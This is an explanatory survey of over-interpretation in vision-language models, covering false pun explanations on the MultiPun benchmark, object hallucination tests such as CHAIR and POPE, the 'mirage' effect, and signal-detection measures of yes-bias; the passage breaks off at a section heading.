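# Over-interpretation in vision-language models: reported links between image and text that are not there

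## What is over-interpretation in a vision-language model?

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Over-interpretation is the error of reporting a meaning, or a link between image and text, that the input does not contain. For example, a model may report a pun in a plain caption, sarcasm in a sincere meme, or a hidden feeling in someone who has only leaned forward.

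Puns make the failure easy to see because a reader can check their parts. *I See What You Did There* (Xu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) introduces MultiPun, a test set of captioned cartoons in which some captions are puns and others only resemble them. One cartoon shows two pears holding hands over the caption "We make a great pear". "Pear" sounds like "pair", and the pears behave like a couple, so the drawing supports both words. The researchers then replaced the pears with bananas in both the drawing and the caption, which became "We make a great banana". This version has no pun, because "banana" does not sound like "pair" or any other word for a couple and has no second meaning that fits.

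GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, explained both cartoons as puns. For the pears, it correctly named "pair" as the hidden word. For the bananas, it answered that the word names the fruit and also "metaphorically refers to the idea of being a 'pair' or 'team'". The prompt had ruled out such answers by instructing the model to answer "not a pun" unless there was a real sound-alike or an established second meaning. The prompt also quoted the pear caption as its example, so GPT-4o's success on the pears is weak evidence of understanding. The example may also have contributed to the appearance of "pair" in the answer about bananas.

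### From a picture to an answer

OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's design in detail, but many open vision-language models share a layout that *ConvCue* (2026) describes in three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into visual tokens, which are vectors (rows of numbers). Each visual token corresponds to a place in the image, though it may also carry information about the surroundings. A projector converts these tokens into a form the language model can use alongside words. The language model takes the converted tokens and the written prompt, which software has split into text tokens (words or pieces of words), and writes the answer.

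It writes one token at a time. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the image, the prompt and whatever it has written so far. It then takes the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step, a loop that *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) sets out for language models in general. If v stands for the visual tokens, x for the prompt and y₁ to yₙ for the tokens of the answer, the probability of a whole answer is a product of these steps:

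p(y₁, …, yₙ | v, x) = p(y₁ | v, x) × p(y₂ | y₁, v, x) × … × p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, v, x)

Training raises this probability for the answers in the training data. The visual tokens serve only as input. The *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) explains that developers leave them out of the training loss, the quantity that training reduces, because the model has to predict text, not pictures.

The drawing of the bananas can therefore affect the answer only by making some words more likely than others. This basic design has no step that checks whether "banana" sounds like "pair". A model can write out such a check before it answers, but the check is also predicted text and can go wrong in the same way.

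### Why a fluent "yes" is always available

Suppose the prompt asks whether a cartoon and its caption form a pun. "Yes" and "no" are both grammatical replies whatever the picture shows, and the model gives each of them some probability. Unlike a "no", a "yes" usually needs a reason, and a language model can nearly always produce one. The caption's nouns have associations in the text that the model learned from, and almost any two ideas fit a sentence of the form "the word refers to this and also suggests that". GPT-4o's sentence about the banana is on topic and well formed, and it reads much like the explanation of a real pun.

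The order of writing may also matter. MultiPun's explanation task requires the true-or-false verdict first and the reasons after it. If a model answers directly and its verdict is "true", its explanation continues from that verdict. The explanation can also contradict the verdict. Zhou, Mohammad and colleagues (2026), in *I Came, I Saw, I Explained*, tested eight models on internet memes using a similar format. Qwen2.5-VL-72B labelled a motivational meme sarcastic and then explained that it contained no sarcasm.

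Models differ in whether they favour "yes" on yes/no questions, so this preference has to be measured for each model. *VaPR* (2025) reports that versions of LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL favoured "yes" on questions about images, even where the correct answer was "no". Further training on preferred and rejected answers reduced this tendency, and in some cases the models came to answer "no" more often than "yes". *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that text-only models also vary, with some leaning strongly towards "yes" and others strongly towards "no".

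A model can over-interpret without accepting everything. Zangari and Marcuzzo (2025), in *Pun Unintended*, studied puns in text alone and spoiled 200 of them by replacing the word that made the joke work. In one example, "attention" became "ukulele", and GPT-4o still explained the sentence as a pun. When the replacement was a nonsense phrase that sounded like the original ("Long fairy tales have a tendency to brag gone", where the pun had "dragon"), GPT-4o, the best of the seven models overall, rejected only 33% of the spoiled sentences. Yet the models rejected about 80% or more of the randomly generated control sentences, so the spoiled puns misled them by keeping the form of a joke.

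### The basic terms

The *cue* is the feature that would make a reported link real. For a pun like the one on "pear", Xu and colleagues divide the cue into four parts: the word in the caption ("pear"), the hidden word it sounds like ("pair"), the object in the drawing (the fruit) and the behaviour that the hidden word suggests (acting as a couple). The cue is present when the four fit together. In a pun on a single word with two meanings, such as a drawing of an electric fan cheering in a stadium with the caption "I'm your biggest fan", the printed word and the hidden word are the same.

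A test item is a *positive item* if it contains the cue and a *negative item* if it does not. The banana cartoon keeps the hand-holding and the sentence pattern of the original, so it still looks like a joke, but it is a negative item because it lacks the cue. A model over-interprets a negative item when it reports the link anyway. The *forced association* is the specific link it invents. GPT-4o gave the word "banana" a meaning it does not have, "pair". On another negative item, in which two bananas hug above the words "You are my banana mate", Google's Gemini 3 Pro instead invented a sound match, claiming that "banana" sounds like "soul".

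The rest of such an answer can be perfectly accurate. The bananas are in the drawing, they are holding hands, and the caption does contain their name. This separates over-interpretation from object hallucination, in which a model reports an object that is not in the image. Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, draw a similar line for text-only models and compare the failure to the human habit of "connecting the dots" in random data. They define a score for it:

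IPP(M; S, r) = E_M(S, r) − E_evid(S, r)

Here S is the evidence, r is a possible relation among its elements, E_M is how strongly the model M perceives that relation, and E_evid is how strongly the evidence supports it. A positive score means that the model perceives the relation more strongly than the evidence supports. Nobody can observe E_M directly, so the researchers infer it from answers. In one task, they asked people and models to rate how closely two events were connected on a scale from 1 to 7, with 4 marked "uncertain". They counted an average rating significantly above 4 as an illusory pattern. Negative items make over-interpretation easier to measure because their designers keep the support for the link as close to zero as they can.

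### A missing link and a badly explained one

A model can also recognise a real pun but explain it wrongly. Another MultiPun cartoon shows a wooden plank with a sleepy face over the caption "I'm so board". The joke is that "board" sounds like "bored". GPT-4o recognised a pun but explained it as two meanings of the word "board", a plank and a state of boredom. This explanation is wrong about English, but the link between image and caption is real, unlike in the bananas example, where there was no link to explain.

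Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2025) build this distinction into their scoring in *Mind the Motions*. Their test set, Motion2Mind, consists of short video clips of people making gestures, and the model has to choose what each gesture reveals about the person's state of mind. Some gestures are "invalid", meaning they are plainly visible but point to no particular mental state. The researchers define over-interpretation as giving a meaning to an invalid gesture. They classify choosing the wrong meaning for a gesture that does have one separately, as an "error positive". In one clip, a person simply sits forward, and OpenAI's o1 interpreted this as an intention to show empathy. The same scheme can be applied to puns as follows.

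| Caption and picture | Answer | Category |
|---|---|---|
| "We make a great pear" (two pears holding hands) | A pun on "pair" | True positive |
| "Good knight" (a chess knight in bed) | Not a pun | False negative, or under-interpretation |
| "I'm so board" (a sleepy plank) | A pun, because "board" also means boredom | Error positive |
| "We make a great banana" (two bananas holding hands) | A pun, because "banana" also means a pair | False positive, or over-interpretation |
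| "We make a great banana" (two bananas holding hands) | Not a pun | True negative |

A plain yes/no test would mark the answer about the plank as correct, because it measures whether a model accepts links that exist and rejects links that don't. It doesn't measure the quality of the model's explanations.

### Where the word comes from

Machine-learning researchers first used "overinterpretation" for a different problem, found in image classifiers, which are programs that assign a picture to one of a fixed set of categories. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) searched each picture for a small set of pixels that could keep a classifier confident in its original answer when the rest were masked. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten categories, classifiers stayed confident with 95% of the pixels masked,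 when people could no longer make out anything meaningful. New classifiers trained only on these fragments lost little accuracy, using 5% of the pixels on CIFAR-10 and 10% on the larger ImageNet collection. The fragments therefore contained real statistical patterns from the data sets, though not ones that a person would recognise as a dog or a ship.

Those classifiers often gave the right label based on evidence that means nothing to a person. GPT-4o, by contrast, gave the wrong verdict on the bananas, for reasons that anyone can read and refute. The two problems may also need different remedies, because a classifier of this kind can overinterpret while scoring very well on its benchmark.

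The older sense spread to other fields, such as models of program code in *Do Pre-trained Language Models Indeed Understand Software Engineering Tasks?* (2022). *Position* (2024) applies the word to people, warning that human observers over-interpret the output of AI systems and see general intelligence in it too readily. The present sense took hold in 2025 and 2026. Lee and colleagues used it for body language in November 2025. In March 2026, Zhou and colleagues applied it to memes, such as a picture of a determined baby with the words "Planning Like A Boss", in which Google's Gemma 3 12B found sarcasm on the ground that real planning is often chaotic. A month later, Xu and colleagues wrote of both "over-interpretation" and "forced associations" in puns. *Computational Humor with Multimodal LLMs*, a survey by Liang, Hu and colleagues (2026), uses another name, listing "hallucinated intent"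 among the weaknesses of models that learn to label humour in images.

### Deciding that nothing is there

We can call an answer over-interpretation only if we know that the link it reports is absent, and for some material people disagree about that. Zhou and colleagues found two memes that an existing data set labelled "not sarcastic" but that models called sarcastic. Two human raters read the models' explanations and judged them sound. In another data set they used, which covers irony, metaphor and other figures of speech, the original annotators had reached a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.42 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect). An answer scored as a false positive on material like this may be a defensible reading that only a minority of people share.

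Body language raises the same problem. The "invalid" label in Motion2Mind depends on a single published dictionary of gestures and on annotators' judgement of the scene, with a second annotator checking each case. When Lee and colleagues gave the test to people, experts agreed with the "invalid" labels 86.3% of the time and non-experts 73.3%. Non-experts saw a meaning in more than a quarter of the gestures labelled meaningless, so a model's error rate on these items should be compared with that figure rather than with zero.

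Constructed negative items are more reliable, because their makers know which cue they removed. They still need checking, since a replacement word can create a new joke, and Zangari and Marcuzzo concede that their data may contain "accidental" puns. For MultiPun, three doctoral students reviewed every item, and Xu and colleagues kept those that at least two of them accepted. Agreement was substantial, with a kappa of 0.78. But the reviewers also judged the quality of the image and the naturalness of the caption, so the kappa does not measure agreement on the absence of a pun alone.

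An item is also negative only for a particular question. The cartoon of two bananas declaring themselves a great banana may well amuse someone because it is absurd, so a model would be wrong to claim it contains a pun but not to call it funny. Even when the question is about puns, the reference answer can be too narrow. One MultiPun cartoon shows a bowl of soup bowling, with the caption "Super bowl", and the benchmark's explanation is based on the two senses of "bowl". Gemini 3 Pro pointed instead to "soup-er". The researchers list this as an error, though many readers would accept it as a second pun in the same picture.

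## How does it differ from object hallucination?

Object hallucination is a false claim about which objects a picture contains, such as reporting a bottle on a table that holds only plates. In a forced association, the model may identify every object correctly and be wrong only about the link between image and text, so a test that checks only for objects will miss the error.

### Testing for absent objects

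Researchers commonly use two measures of object hallucination. CHAIR, which dates from 2018, scores the captions that a model writes. One version, in the notation of *From Pixels to Prompts*, is

CHAIRᵢ = |O_cap \ O_img| / |O_cap|

where O_cap is the set of objects that the caption mentions and O_img is the set of objects in the image. The numerator counts the objects that appear only in the caption, so a score of 0 means that the caption invented none.

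Li, Du and colleagues (2023) found in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* that CHAIR scores depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. LLaVA, an early open model, scored 10.5% when asked for "a short caption" and 18.8% when asked for "a brief description". They therefore proposed POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), which replaces captions with yes/no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?"

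The usual version of POPE has 500 photographs from MSCOCO, a collection in which annotators marked 80 kinds of object. Each photograph comes with three questions about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. The absent objects are chosen at random, by how common they are in the collection, or by how often they appear alongside the objects in the photograph. With the last method, a photograph of a laptop and a mouse might come with a question about a keyboard.

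In 2023, LLaVA, mPLUG-Owl and MultiModal-GPT answered "yes" to at least 95% of the questions in each of POPE's three versions, which differ in how the absent objects are chosen. InstructBLIP, the best of the five models, was 88.7% accurate when the absent objects were random, but 74.4% accurate when they were objects that often appear with those in the photograph. POPE's main score, F1, partly hides a preference for "yes". It combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are correct) with recall (the share of present objects that the model says "yes" to). MultiModal-GPT always answered "yes" in two of the three versions. A model that does this has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1), or about 67%.

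### The tests in 2026

POPE no longer separates good models well. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, had two people relabel its photographs and found that 9.3% of the "yes" labels were wrong and another 13.8% were ambiguous. Of the "no" labels, 1.7% were wrong and 4.3% were ambiguous. Correcting the labels moved InternVL2.5-26B from first to tenth among 17 models by average F1. Many models answered "yes" for more than 90% of the objects that were present and "no" for more than 90% of those that were absent, which leaves little room to measure progress.

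A model can score well on POPE and still report objects that aren't there. PaliGemma-3B, a small open model from Google, wrongly answered "yes" to only 138 of POPE's 4,500 questions about absent objects. But *DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) searched a much larger collection of web images for pictures that would lead PaliGemma and two versions of LLaVA-NeXT to report an absent object, using an object detector to exclude pictures that contained the object. It found more than 950,000 such images across 380 kinds of object, in over 19,000 groups of similar pictures. In one group, a model reported a leopard in pictures of beads.

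The wording of a question can also bring the error back. In *PVFH-Bench*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) took 258 MSCOCO photographs and chose for each an absent object that resembles a present one, such as a magazine where the photograph shows a newspaper. They tested ten models, five of them both with and without a reasoning mode. On average, the models recognised the real object 97.4% of the time. They correctly said "no" 77.8% of the time when asked whether the look-alike was there, but rejected the premise only 43.5% of the time when the question assumed it was there, for instance by asking where the magazine was.

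POPE and CHAIR are still in use. *When Instruction-Visual Binding Weakens* (November 2026) reports gains on both for LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, two models from 2023. According to *From Pixels to Prompts*, no single measure of faithfulness has become standard, and researchers usually report CHAIR and POPE together with task-specific tests. *DO-Bench* (2026) still concerns objects, but its diagnosis is finer. It tries to separate objects that a model reports because the scene makes them likely from objects that it misjudges because they are hard to see.

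### What an object test misses

GPT-4o's false explanation of "We make a great banana" as a pun mentions one kind of object, the banana, and the drawing contains bananas. The explanation's CHAIR score is therefore 0/1 = 0, the best possible. A model that gives this explanation could also answer "yes" when asked whether the image contains a banana and "no" when asked about a pear, and both answers would be correct under POPE. Neither CHAIR nor POPE measures whether "banana" also means a pair, as the explanation claims.

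The two errors take different evidence to refute. Anyone can refute the claim about the bottle by looking at the table, but checking whether the bananas' name has a second meaning takes knowledge of English. Similarly, the video clip in Motion2Mind shows that the person sat forward, but deciding whether this expressed empathy takes knowledge of people and of the situation.

Some definitions of hallucination cover both errors. *From Pixels to Prompts* applies the word to any fluent, plausible statement that the image does not support, and Xu and colleagues use it for all the false puns in their error analysis. A forced association is a hallucination in this wider sense, but not an object hallucination. A low rate of object hallucination is weak evidence that a model makes few forced associations.

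### Four patterns of false pun

Xu and colleagues sort the false positives on MultiPun into four patterns and illustrate each with a real pun and a changed version that a model still classified as a pun. They do not report how often each pattern occurs.

| Pattern | Original pun | Changed caption | What the model claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong pun word | "I'm your biggest fan" | "I'm your biggest lamp in the room" | "Lamp" stands in for "fan" (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
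| Invented sound match | "You are my sole mate" | "You are my banana mate" | "Banana" sounds like "soul" (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| Invented meaning | "We make a great pear" | "We make a great banana" | "Banana" also refers to a pair or team (GPT-4o) |
| Absent object | "It's our first date" | "It's our first romantic meeting" | The picture shows two dates, the fruit, holding menus (Qwen3-VL-30B) |

The researchers describe the lamp error as a failure to read, in which the model replaces the word on the page with the one that usually completes the idiom. Their example is slightly different, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly gave "lamp" as the word in the caption and defined it as a lighting fixture before naming "fan" as the hidden word. Many English speakers would also think of "fan" because they know the phrase, but that association alone does not make the caption a pun.

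Gemini 3 Pro also completed an idiom. The original cartoon shows two shoe soles hugging, and Gemini correctly explained that "sole" sounds like "soul". When bananas replaced the soles, the word "mate" and the hug remained, and Gemini again supplied "soul", this time with a false claim about pronunciation. GPT-4o made no claim about sound in the banana cartoon. It listed "banana" as both the printed word and the hidden word, in effect claiming that "banana" has two meanings.

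These three answers name the objects correctly. Only the absent-object pattern is object hallucination, and the paper describes it in two ways. In the main text, the word "date" in the caption leads a model to report a date, the fruit, in a picture of an apple. In the table of examples, the caption is "It's our first romantic meeting", which does not contain the word "date". This caption belongs to a group of negative items in which the researchers replaced the pun word with a plain statement of its hidden meaning. They mention drawing a new picture only for the other group, in which an unrelated object, such as a banana, replaces the original one.

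If the reworded caption was paired with the original picture, the picture probably does show dates, since the pun on "date" depends on them. Qwen3-VL-30B would then have named the objects correctly, and its error would be a forced association, the further claim that "meeting" can mean the fruit. The version in the main text, with the apple, is a clear case of object hallucination.

### Wrong properties and missing concepts

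In attribute hallucination, a model identifies an object correctly but gives it a property it lacks. *When Visual Signals Mislead* (Zhang, Zhan and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a denim jacket that a model calls leather. A test that checks only for objects would miss this error, as it would miss a forced association, because the jacket is there. But a wrong attribute, unlike a forced association, is a claim about what the picture shows, so a good enough view of the jacket would refute it.

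Concept association bias is more closely related to over-interpretation. *When are Lemons Purple?* (Tang, Yamada and colleagues, 2023; first posted in 2022) describes it in CLIP, a contrastive model that scores how well an image and a text match. The paper reports that CLIP tends to treat its input as a bag of concepts, without keeping track of which property belongs to which object. CLIP also tends to pair a concept that appears in only the image or only the text with something in the other. Suppose a picture shows a lemon and an eggplant, and CLIP is used to pick the colour of the lemon. The word "lemon" already matches the lemon in the picture, but nothing in the text matches the eggplant. CLIP may then prefer "purple" to "yellow", because "purple" matches the eggplant.

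The bias resembles the false puns in that two things that usually go together lead the model to a relation that the input does not contain. But the bias may not cause the false puns. Tang and colleagues found it widely in models trained with a contrastive objective, and little or no sign of it in a model trained only to predict the next token. Some models that write answers, such as LLaVA-1.5, take their image encoder from CLIP and so might inherit part of the problem, though the finding about next-token training gives some reason to doubt that they do.

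### Describing an image that was never there

The "mirage" effect goes further than any of these errors, because the model receives no image at all. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) define it in *Mirage* as describing non-existent visual input without expressing doubt or noting that the description is hypothetical. They wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 questions about images in 20 categories, and sent it to models with no images attached. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas licence plate with the number "BYR 3342" and a crowd of 98 people. Asked about the same non-existent tissue slide, GPT-5 reported kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported heart muscle.

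The models tested, which also included Claude Opus 4.5 and other versions of GPT-5, did this more than 60% of the time on average. Most reached 90–100% when the prompt also told them to base statements on the visual evidence, an instruction similar to those common in evaluations. GPT-5 judged whether each answer mentioned a missing image or showed uncertainty. Every other answer counted as a mirage, so the rates could include confident replies that described nothing in particular. The researchers also note that the effect was less common in the companies' own chat interfaces than through the developer interface.

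Later studies extended the test to blank and unrelated images. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) reports mirage rates of 57.3–75.0% for 14 models on 19,004 samples. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) reports rates of 45.0–88.2% for open models on black images and images unrelated to the question.

A mirage can even yield a correct answer. Asadi and colleagues gave four leading models the questions from six visual benchmarks without the images, and the models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy on average. Some of this is luck, because most of the questions offer a fixed set of answers, but the wording of a question can also give its answer away. Ahmed and colleagues show why ordinary training may tolerate this. If Q is the question, V the image and A the answer, then the lowest training loss that a model can reach without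 using the image exceeds the lowest loss with it by

H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

Here H is the remaining uncertainty about the answer, and I is the information the image adds once the question is known. When the question nearly determines the answer, I is close to zero, and a model can answer almost as well if it ignores the image.

This could matter for puns, because a caption such as "You are my banana mate" suggests "soul mate" with or without a drawing. *Mirage Probes* (2026) proposes looking for mirage-like answers when an image is present by comparing a model's answer with the one it gives without the image. Running this comparison on MultiPun would show whether a model had found its false pun in the caption alone. Xu and colleagues do not report such a test. Even if the answers matched, the error would still be a forced association, because the false claim is about the link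 between image and text.

### Would fixing object hallucination fix forced associations?

Perfect object recognition would fix some over-interpretations, because the two errors overlap when a misidentified object supports a false link. For example, a model that sees pears where the drawing shows apples could report a pun on "pair", and correcting the object would remove the support for that link. But perfect recognition would not fix the lamp, "soul" and "pair" errors, because the models that made them had already identified the objects.

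A model can be fairly good at rejecting absent objects but poor at rejecting absent puns. Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct correctly denied the presence of look-alike objects 80.6% of the time in the direct questions of Wang and colleagues, but it wrongly accepted more than 80% of the non-puns as puns in MultiPun's simplest task. The comparison is rough because one test uses photographs and the other cartoons, and the pun prompt did not define a pun.

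There is also evidence that a remedy for one visual error may not work on another. Zhang and colleagues tested two methods meant to reduce hallucination by weakening the influence of language habits on the answer. Neither lowered the rate at which three models accepted wrong colours or materials. The rate rose for colour. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, it went from 33.8% to 38.0% with one method and to 36.5% with the other. Their analysis of the models' output scores traced most of these errors to the visual signal rather than language habits. Puns may differ, since language habits seem to play a large part in completing "soul mate".

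Training can reduce the errors it targets. Augustin and colleagues reduced object hallucination in PaliGemma by training it further on images that had caused the error. Ahmed and colleagues cut mirage rates to between 2.9% and 18.1% by training models to decline to answer when the image was blank or wrong, but versions of one model then also declined 3.5–25.0% of questions with valid images. Neither team tested puns, and the second method doesn't cover cases like the banana cartoon, where the image is present and relevant and only the link is missing.

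Xu and colleagues treat the errors as separate problems in Pun-CoT, the prompt they designed to reduce them. They instruct the model to describe the objects without guessing from the text, then copy the exact words of the caption, and only then check whether the sound or meaning supports a pun. They tested the three steps together, so their results do not show the effect of the object check alone.

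A direct test would run a model on MultiPun before and after training against object hallucination. If the training improved only object recognition, only the false puns that rest on an absent object should become rarer. A fall in all four patterns would be harder to interpret, because training on absent objects may simply teach a model to answer "no" more often. The test would also have to check whether the model still accepted the real puns.

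## How do true-negative rates and paired test sets reveal it?

A test for over-interpretation has to include items that lack the link being tested and report results on those items separately. Otherwise, a model that labels every caption a pun can score as well as or better than one that can tell puns from other captions.

### Counting right and wrong answers

The usual scores combine four counts: puns the model accepts (true positives, TP) or rejects (false negatives, FN), and non-puns it accepts (false positives, FP) or rejects (true negatives, TN).

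TPR = TP / (TP + FN)

TNR = TN / (TN + FP)

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

F1 = 2 × precision × TPR / (precision + TPR) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

The true-positive rate (TPR), also called recall or the hit rate, is the share of puns that the model accepts. The true-negative rate (TNR), or specificity, is the share of non-puns that it rejects. One minus the TNR is the false-positive rate, which here is the rate of over-interpretation. Precision and F1 are the same measures as in POPE.

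MultiPun contains 194 homophonic puns, which play on two words that sound alike, and 388 non-puns made from them, two for each pun. In its simplest task, detection, the model answers whether the cartoon and caption form a pun. Qwen3-VL-30B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, had a true-positive rate of 0.990 and a true-negative rate of 0.018 on these items. Xu and colleagues averaged their results over three runs, so the counts below are approximate.

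| | Model says "pun" | Model says "not a pun" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pun | 192 (true positives) | 2 (false negatives) | 194 |
| Not a pun | 381 (false positives) | 7 (true negatives) | 388 |

Qwen3-VL-30B-Instruct labeled 573 of the 582 items as puns, though only a third of the items (194) were puns. It was right on 192 of those 573, a precision of 0.34. Its F1 was 0.50, the same as that of a program that always answered "pun". If the test had contained only the 194 puns, the model would have scored 99%.

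A test of only puns could not have exposed this. It would have no false positives or true negatives, so the TNR would be undefined (0/0), and any model that said "pun" at least once would have a precision of 100%. It would also wrongly rank Qwen3-VL-30B-Instruct above GPT-5.1, which accepted fewer of the puns (93.3%) but rejected 37.9% of the non-puns, compared with Qwen's 1.8%. On a test of only non-puns, a model could get a perfect score by always saying "no".

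F1 also depends on the share of positive items. A model that always says "yes" scores 0.67 on POPE, where half of the items are positive, but 0.50 here. TPR and TNR do not change with this share, but precision does, and it can be much lower in ordinary use than on a test. If one captioned picture in a hundred were a pun and GPT-5.1 kept the same TPR and TNR, only about 1.5% of its pun claims would be correct.

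Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of agreement, and pₑ is the share expected if the two sides gave each answer as often as they do but independently. Qwen3-VL-30B-Instruct agreed with the correct labels on 199 of 582 items, so pₒ is 0.342. It said "pun" 573 times and 194 items are puns, so pₑ is (573/582 × 194/582) + (9/582 × 388/582), or 0.338. Kappa is then 0.005, which is almost exactly chance. Xu and colleagues describe their kappa as the agreement between a model's answers to two wordings of the question, but the values they print match the model's agreement with the correct labels, as calculated here.

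### Sensitivity and threshold

A low TNR can mean that a model cannot tell puns from non-puns. It can also mean that the model can tell them apart to some extent but says "pun" on too little evidence. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in experimental psychology, separates these two problems. It assumes that each item gives the model some amount of evidence for a pun, that this amount is higher on average for puns, and that the model says "pun" whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. If the evidence follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) for both kinds of item, with the same spread, then

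d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the TPR and F is the false-positive rate. The function z turns a rate into a distance from the middle of the bell curve in standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average pun and the average non-pun, and is 0 for a model that cannot tell them apart. The threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the two averages is c, which is negative for a model that is biased towards "yes". With a neutral threshold (c = 0), a d′ of 1, 2 or 3 gives 69%, 84% or 93% correct answers.

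For GPT-5.1, H is 0.933 and F is 1 − 0.379, or 0.621:

d′ = 1.50 − 0.31 = 1.19

c = −½ (1.50 + 0.31) = −0.90

GPT-5.1 can therefore tell puns from non-puns to some extent, but its threshold is so low that even the average non-pun exceeds it. With the same sensitivity and a neutral threshold, it would accept about 72% of the puns and reject about 72% of the non-puns. Qwen3-VL-30B-Instruct has a d′ of about 0.2 and a c of about −2.2, so a stricter threshold would mostly replace its false positives with missed puns.

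A single answer can change these estimates substantially when a rate is close to 0 or 1. If Qwen3-VL-30B-Instruct had missed three puns instead of two, its d′ would have been 0.06 instead of 0.22. If it had missed none, z(H) would have been infinite. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (Rayeed, Ma and colleagues, 2026) avoids infinite values with a log-linear correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of "yes" answers and 1 to the number of items before calculating each rate.

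The correction leaves a related problem, which *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) describes for text-only models. When every model has a hit rate near 1, differences in d′ reflect only the false-positive rate, and d′ and c can no longer separate sensitivity from a preference for one answer. This is a concern for MultiPun's detection task, where all 11 models accepted more than 90% of the puns, so their d′ values are less certain than their TNRs.

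*Not Another Text Benchmark* (2026) tested whether models would report a moment of contact that a video had left out. Qwen2.5-72B and Gemini 2.5 Pro were about equally accurate, at 60% and 58%, and had the same sensitivity (d′ = 0.51). But Qwen2.5-72B correctly rejected 63% of the items where the contact was missing, while Gemini rejected only 33%, because Gemini was biased toward reporting contact (c = −0.70) and Qwen2.5-72B was nearly unbiased (c = +0.08).

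Differences in threshold can reverse a ranking of models. In *GeoContext*, Zhang and Wang (2026) asked five vision-language models whether a photograph was taken within 150 metres of a claimed place. The models' order by accuracy was the reverse of their order by sensitivity.

### Real photographs that models call AI-made

A study of portraits shows how far a threshold can distort a model's answers. In *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (August 2026), Kim, Kim and colleagues showed 19 models 66 real photographs and 132 AI-made versions of the same people, one at a time. The models first saw four labelled examples, then had to label each portrait "real" or "AI". In an earlier study, 1,667 adults had done the same task on shorter sets of these portraits. If AI-made portraits count as positives, calling a real photograph AI-made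 is a false positive, much like finding a pun in a plain caption.

Claude Opus 4.8 recognised 96.2% of the AI-made portraits but only 31.8% of the real photographs. Its c was −1.10 and its answers give a d′ of about 1.3, both close to GPT-5.1's values on puns. With the same sensitivity and a neutral threshold, it would have judged about 74% of the real photographs correctly, so most of its false alarms were due to its threshold. Llama 4 Maverick had the opposite bias, with a c of +1.45. It judged 98.5% of the real photographs correctly but missed most of the AI-made ones.

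Higher sensitivity (d′) did not guarantee a less biased threshold (c). Claude Fable 5 had the highest d′ in the study, 3.41, compared with 2.33 for people in their twenties. It detected all 132 AI-made portraits but also called 22.7% of the real photographs AI-made, and its c of −0.97 shows a bias toward that answer. People's average c was close to 0 in every age group, and their accuracy fell with age because their sensitivity fell.

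The models' explanations were a poor guide to whether their answers were correct. Kim and colleagues sorted 3,738 one-sentence explanations by the features they mentioned. When a model mentioned overly smooth skin or surfaces, its accuracy was 24.4 percentage points higher than usual on AI-made portraits but 77.6 points lower on real photographs. Models that answered "AI" tended to call a portrait too smooth whether or not it was AI-made, so labelled real photographs were essential for finding the false positives.

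*Represented but misread* (2026) found that the threshold in text-only models also depends on the prompt as well as the model. Changes meant to make a model favour one answer mainly moved the threshold and left sensitivity roughly the same. In the portrait study, about a quarter of the answers changed at least once when the researchers repeated the test with different labelled examples, though some of this was random variation between runs. A value of c is therefore meaningful only for the prompt that produced it.

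### Asking the question both ways

A model may answer "yes" to "Is this a pun?" because it detects evidence for a pun, because the question suggests one, or because it is biased toward the word "yes". The threshold c combines all of these, but asking the question in opposite wordings can help separate them. Suppose a model answers "yes" when asked whether "We make a great banana" contains a pun. If it also answers "yes" when asked whether the caption is free of puns, the two answers contradict each other, which suggests a bias toward "yes". If it answers "no" to the reversed question, its answers are at least consistent.

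Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, turned this idea into a measurement for text-only models. They asked whether using a tool in a given situation was "a wise choice", and in reversed wordings asked, for example, whether it was a mistake. They scored the evidence for using the tool from −3 to +3 by a fixed rule and estimated the score at which each model became more likely than not to favour the tool. If τ is the threshold on the evidence and b is the preference for the word "no", then

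threshold in the original wording = τ + b

threshold in the reversed wording = τ − b

The average of the two measured thresholds gives τ, and half their difference gives b. Of the 16 models tested this way, four had a b of 3 to 4 and a τ within one unit of zero, so their reluctance to recommend a tool was mostly a preference for answering "no". The other 12 were still reluctant after this correction.

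MultiPun also uses two wordings. One prompt asks the model to determine whether the cartoon and caption are a pun, and the other whether they are a "non-pun". In the detection task, however, "true" means "pun" under both prompts, so a model that simply preferred the word "true" would call everything a pun either way.

LLaVA-v1.6-Vicuna-13B, an older open model, did not do this. With the first prompt, it accepted 96.9% of the homophonic puns and 97.7% of the non-puns. With the second, it accepted only about 5% of the puns and 4% of the non-puns. It seems to have followed whichever category the prompt named. For such a model, the TNR from a single prompt mostly reflects the prompt rather than the model's ability to tell puns from non-puns.

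### Scoring matched items together

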